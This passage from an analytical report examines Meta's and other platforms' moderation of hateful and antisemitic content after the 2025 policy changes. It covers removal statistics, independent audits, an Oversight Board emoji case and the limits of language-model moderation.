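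Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that the company had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. Facebook's removals of hateful content also fell 79%, from 5.8 million items in the last quarter of 2024 to 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* puts the figure for early 2025 at 3.4 million, then the lowest since 2018.

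Fewer mistakes can't explain most of the 79% drop in hate removals, from 5.8 million to 1.2 million, unless mistakes were far more common for hate than for other content. If two in ten of the earlier removals were wrong, about 4.6 million were right. Even if all the later removals were right, correct removals still fell by about 3.4 million. The looser rules of January 2025 may have allowed some posts that would previously have been removed, and the amount of hate posted may have differed between the two quarters. When the commissioner asked Good for a plausible explanation of the drop, Good said he didn't know. He agreed that Meta may leave some content up because nobody reports it, and said the company was monitoring how often that happens.

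EFF also objected to the rules themselves, arguing that Meta was applying its free-speech standard selectively by allowing more anti-LGBTQ+ speech in particular. The Lebanon-based digital rights group SMEX argued that user reports are generally less reliable than automated enforcement because people differ in what they report. The automated system that user reports replaced was also unreliable by Meta's own estimate.

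Meta's main reply is that the prevalence of hateful conduct has stayed about the same since 2025. This is relevant evidence because prevalence is measured from a sample of what people view rather than from user reports. But it does depend on how reviewers label the sample, and Meta has attributed changes in the prevalence of nudity to new reviewer training. A post that generalizes about immigrants' behavior may have counted as hateful in 2024 but not in 2025, so prevalence could stay flat while users saw more of what the old rules banned. Comparing prevalence over time will get even harder, since Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company would start using AI in measuring it.

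*Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found four times as many hateful comments on Facebook as in 2025. This points to the opposite trend from Meta's measure, but the count concerns comments, so it can't be compared directly with that measure or applied to images.

### What small audits can show

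In November 2026, the Nexus Project, a group that researches antisemitism, published a test of Instagram's recommendations. The researchers opened a new account that followed only Instagram's official account, searched for "synagogue" and watched a few of the suggested videos. The first was an AI-generated video of Jews in a synagogue worshipping the Antichrist. According to the Nexus Project's *A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram* (2026), nearly the whole feed was antisemitic in less than an hour. When the researchers reported videos, Instagram quickly replied that the videos broke no rules. They also state that Instagram stopped demoting posts that its systems suspect of breaking the rules. If so, Instagram no longer uses demotion as an option between removing a doubtful image and leaving it alone.

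Meta told Harrison Dupré (2026, *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds*) that the Nexus report contained inaccuracies and misrepresented the company's standards. She searched for the same word on a decoy account and also found an AI-generated antisemitic video among the first results. She then searched from a fresh account for neutral terms such as "rabbi" and "Judaism", and opened some of the antisemitic results without liking or following anything. She reports that antisemitic conspiracy theories reached the home feed within 20 minutes.

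These tests are good evidence that Instagram can fill a new user's feed with antisemitic posts after very little activity. They don't show how often this happens to ordinary users, who follow friends and watch other things. They also can't show that the January 2025 change caused these results, because nobody ran the same test in 2024.

CyberWell, an Israeli nonprofit that monitors antisemitism online, used a larger collection in *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026). Its 307 AI-generated posts, from January 2025 to February 2026, had more than 30 million views in total. Platforms had removed 63.5% of the posts.

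| Platform | Share of the posts removed |
|---|---|
| TikTok | 88.2% |
| Meta's platforms | 67% |
| YouTube | 28.1% |
| X | 20% |

YouTube's figure comes from about 57 posts, so it could plausibly be 12 points higher or lower. CyberWell warns that the overall rate is probably higher than usual because the collection contained few posts from X and many violent ones, which platforms remove more readily. The posts that stayed up were mostly implicit and relied on coded language, stereotypes, mockery or labels such as "#satire". This matches the laboratory results, in which detectors do better on open hate than on implied hate. Some violent posts had hundreds of thousands or millions of views before removal, so enforcement can be slow even when the final removal rate is high.

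The ADL's result for Instagram was very different. The platform left up 93% of the hateful and extremist content that ADL researchers reported, according to The Forward's *Moderation cuts leave most extremist, antisemitic content on Instagram unchecked, ADL finds*. Both results can be accurate. The ADL's material included white supremacist networks and sellers of Nazi merchandise, while CyberWell collected AI-generated posts, many of them violent. CyberWell also reports posts to Meta, TikTok and YouTube as a trusted partner, which may have raised the removal rate in its collection.

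Meta relies on user reports, but these may make little difference to whether platforms remove a post. The Jerusalem Post's *Antisemitic social media content often stays online despite users flagging* describes a study from August 2026 in which platforms removed about 19% of the antisemitic posts that users had flagged and about 18% of those that nobody had flagged. If users tend to flag the worst posts, reporting may have made even less difference than the one-point gap suggests.

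Very small audits can't support rankings of platforms. StopAntisemitism, an American campaign group, tracked 49 accounts and 324 posts, and Tech Times UK's *TikTok Beats Instagram and X at Removing Reported Antisemitic Content* (2026) reports that TikTok banned 49% of the accounts flagged to it. Even if all 49 accounts were on TikTok, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way. All these collections also contain only posts the auditors judged hateful, so they can't show how many harmless posts a platform removes, and a platform that deleted everything would get a perfect score.

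### The Oversight Board on emojis and language models

A 2026 decision by the Oversight Board follows two hateful posts through Meta's system. Both date from May 2025 and use monkey emojis to refer to Black people. One is a Brazilian video with a scene from the film *The Hangover* in which two men argue over a monkey. Added words name the men as Barcelona and Real Madrid and refer to boys rising in Brazilian football, and the caption is a monkey emoji. The other is an Instagram comment under a video in which an Irish user condemned a racist incident. Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* describes a different failure at each stage:

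1. Meta's classifier detected both posts as possible violations. It then judged the Brazilian one acceptable, and couldn't tell confidently that the Irish one was in English, so it did nothing.
2. Twelve people reported the Brazilian post and 62 reported the Irish comment, but Meta didn't prioritize either for human review. A routing fault also sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese.
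3. On appeal, human reviewers left both posts up.
4. Meta removed the posts in July 2025, after the Board had chosen the cases.

A lower threshold would not have solved this, because a detector that flagged the monkey emoji would mostly flag harmless posts. The Board looked at the 150 most popular public posts with the emoji on each of Facebook and Instagram and found that most showed monkeys, memes or pranks. Some users who appeared to be Black used the emoji about themselves, and others used it to condemn racism. To recognize racist uses, a detector has to process the video, the caption and the post being answered together.

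The Board recommended that Meta audit the data it uses to train its hateful conduct classifiers, and update it periodically with new hateful uses of emojis in all languages. It also asked Meta to actively monitor emoji abuse before, during and just after major sporting events such as the 2026 World Cup, and called for a common framework against hateful campaigns that don't name their targets. Meta has to respond to these recommendations but doesn't have to follow them.

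Meta told the Board that it now uses large language models more widely to give a second opinion, mainly on content already flagged for removal. Used that way, a model can prevent wrongful removals but can't catch hateful posts that the classifier never marked for removal, such as these two. Meta has since also used language models to find more violations, and credits them with the lower prevalence of nudity on Facebook in 2026.

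When Meta announced wider use of advanced AI in March 2026, the Oversight Board's four co-chairs responded in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in less-used languages, but warned that the models still struggle with sarcasm, humor and coded language, and urged Meta to publish its test results. On October 1, the Board opened a consultation on moderation with language models. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), it asks how such models compare with existing classifiers and reviewers, when they should pass a case to a person, how to test them on images and less-used languages, and how appeals should work. The Board will also draw on confidential early access to Meta's new system, so outsiders may not be able to check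 all of its evidence.

In its reply to the consultation, CyberWell (2026) asked platforms to publish error rates and appeal results for their language models and to test them on real examples of coded hate. One example it gives is an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with a juice box emoji as code for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews".

### How new coded images reach the system

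As with new hate symbols, someone has to recognize a new code before a detector can learn it. At CyberWell, software searches social media in English and Arabic, and analysts check the results and report posts to the platforms. Users and the platforms' own specialists supply other examples. Once a reviewer confirms that a post breaks the rules, the platform can store the image and add it to its classifiers' training data.

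Published times exist for only some of these steps:

| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Meta's correction of the two emoji posts | About two months, and only after the Board chose the cases |
| Bluesky staff's labeling of a post as "intolerant" | Median of 13 days |
| Return of a removed account under new names | Two weeks or less in one case |
| Retraining of Meta's hateful conduct classifiers | Not published |

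Meta took down the account of "Rabbi Goldman", an AI-generated character in antisemitic videos, after a report by the Combat Antisemitism Movement. Jewish Insider's *Meta removes antisemitic AI account 'Rabbi Goldman' after backlash* (2026) found that several new accounts had started posting similar videos within the previous two weeks, and two of them already had 18,500 and 10,000 followers.

Meta trains its classifiers on reports that people have reviewed, so the decisions to leave up the two emoji posts could have taught the classifiers the wrong label, as with the Pied Piper cartoon. Posts that nobody reports may never enter the training data, so Meta's move toward user reports could also leave its classifiers with fewer examples of new codes.
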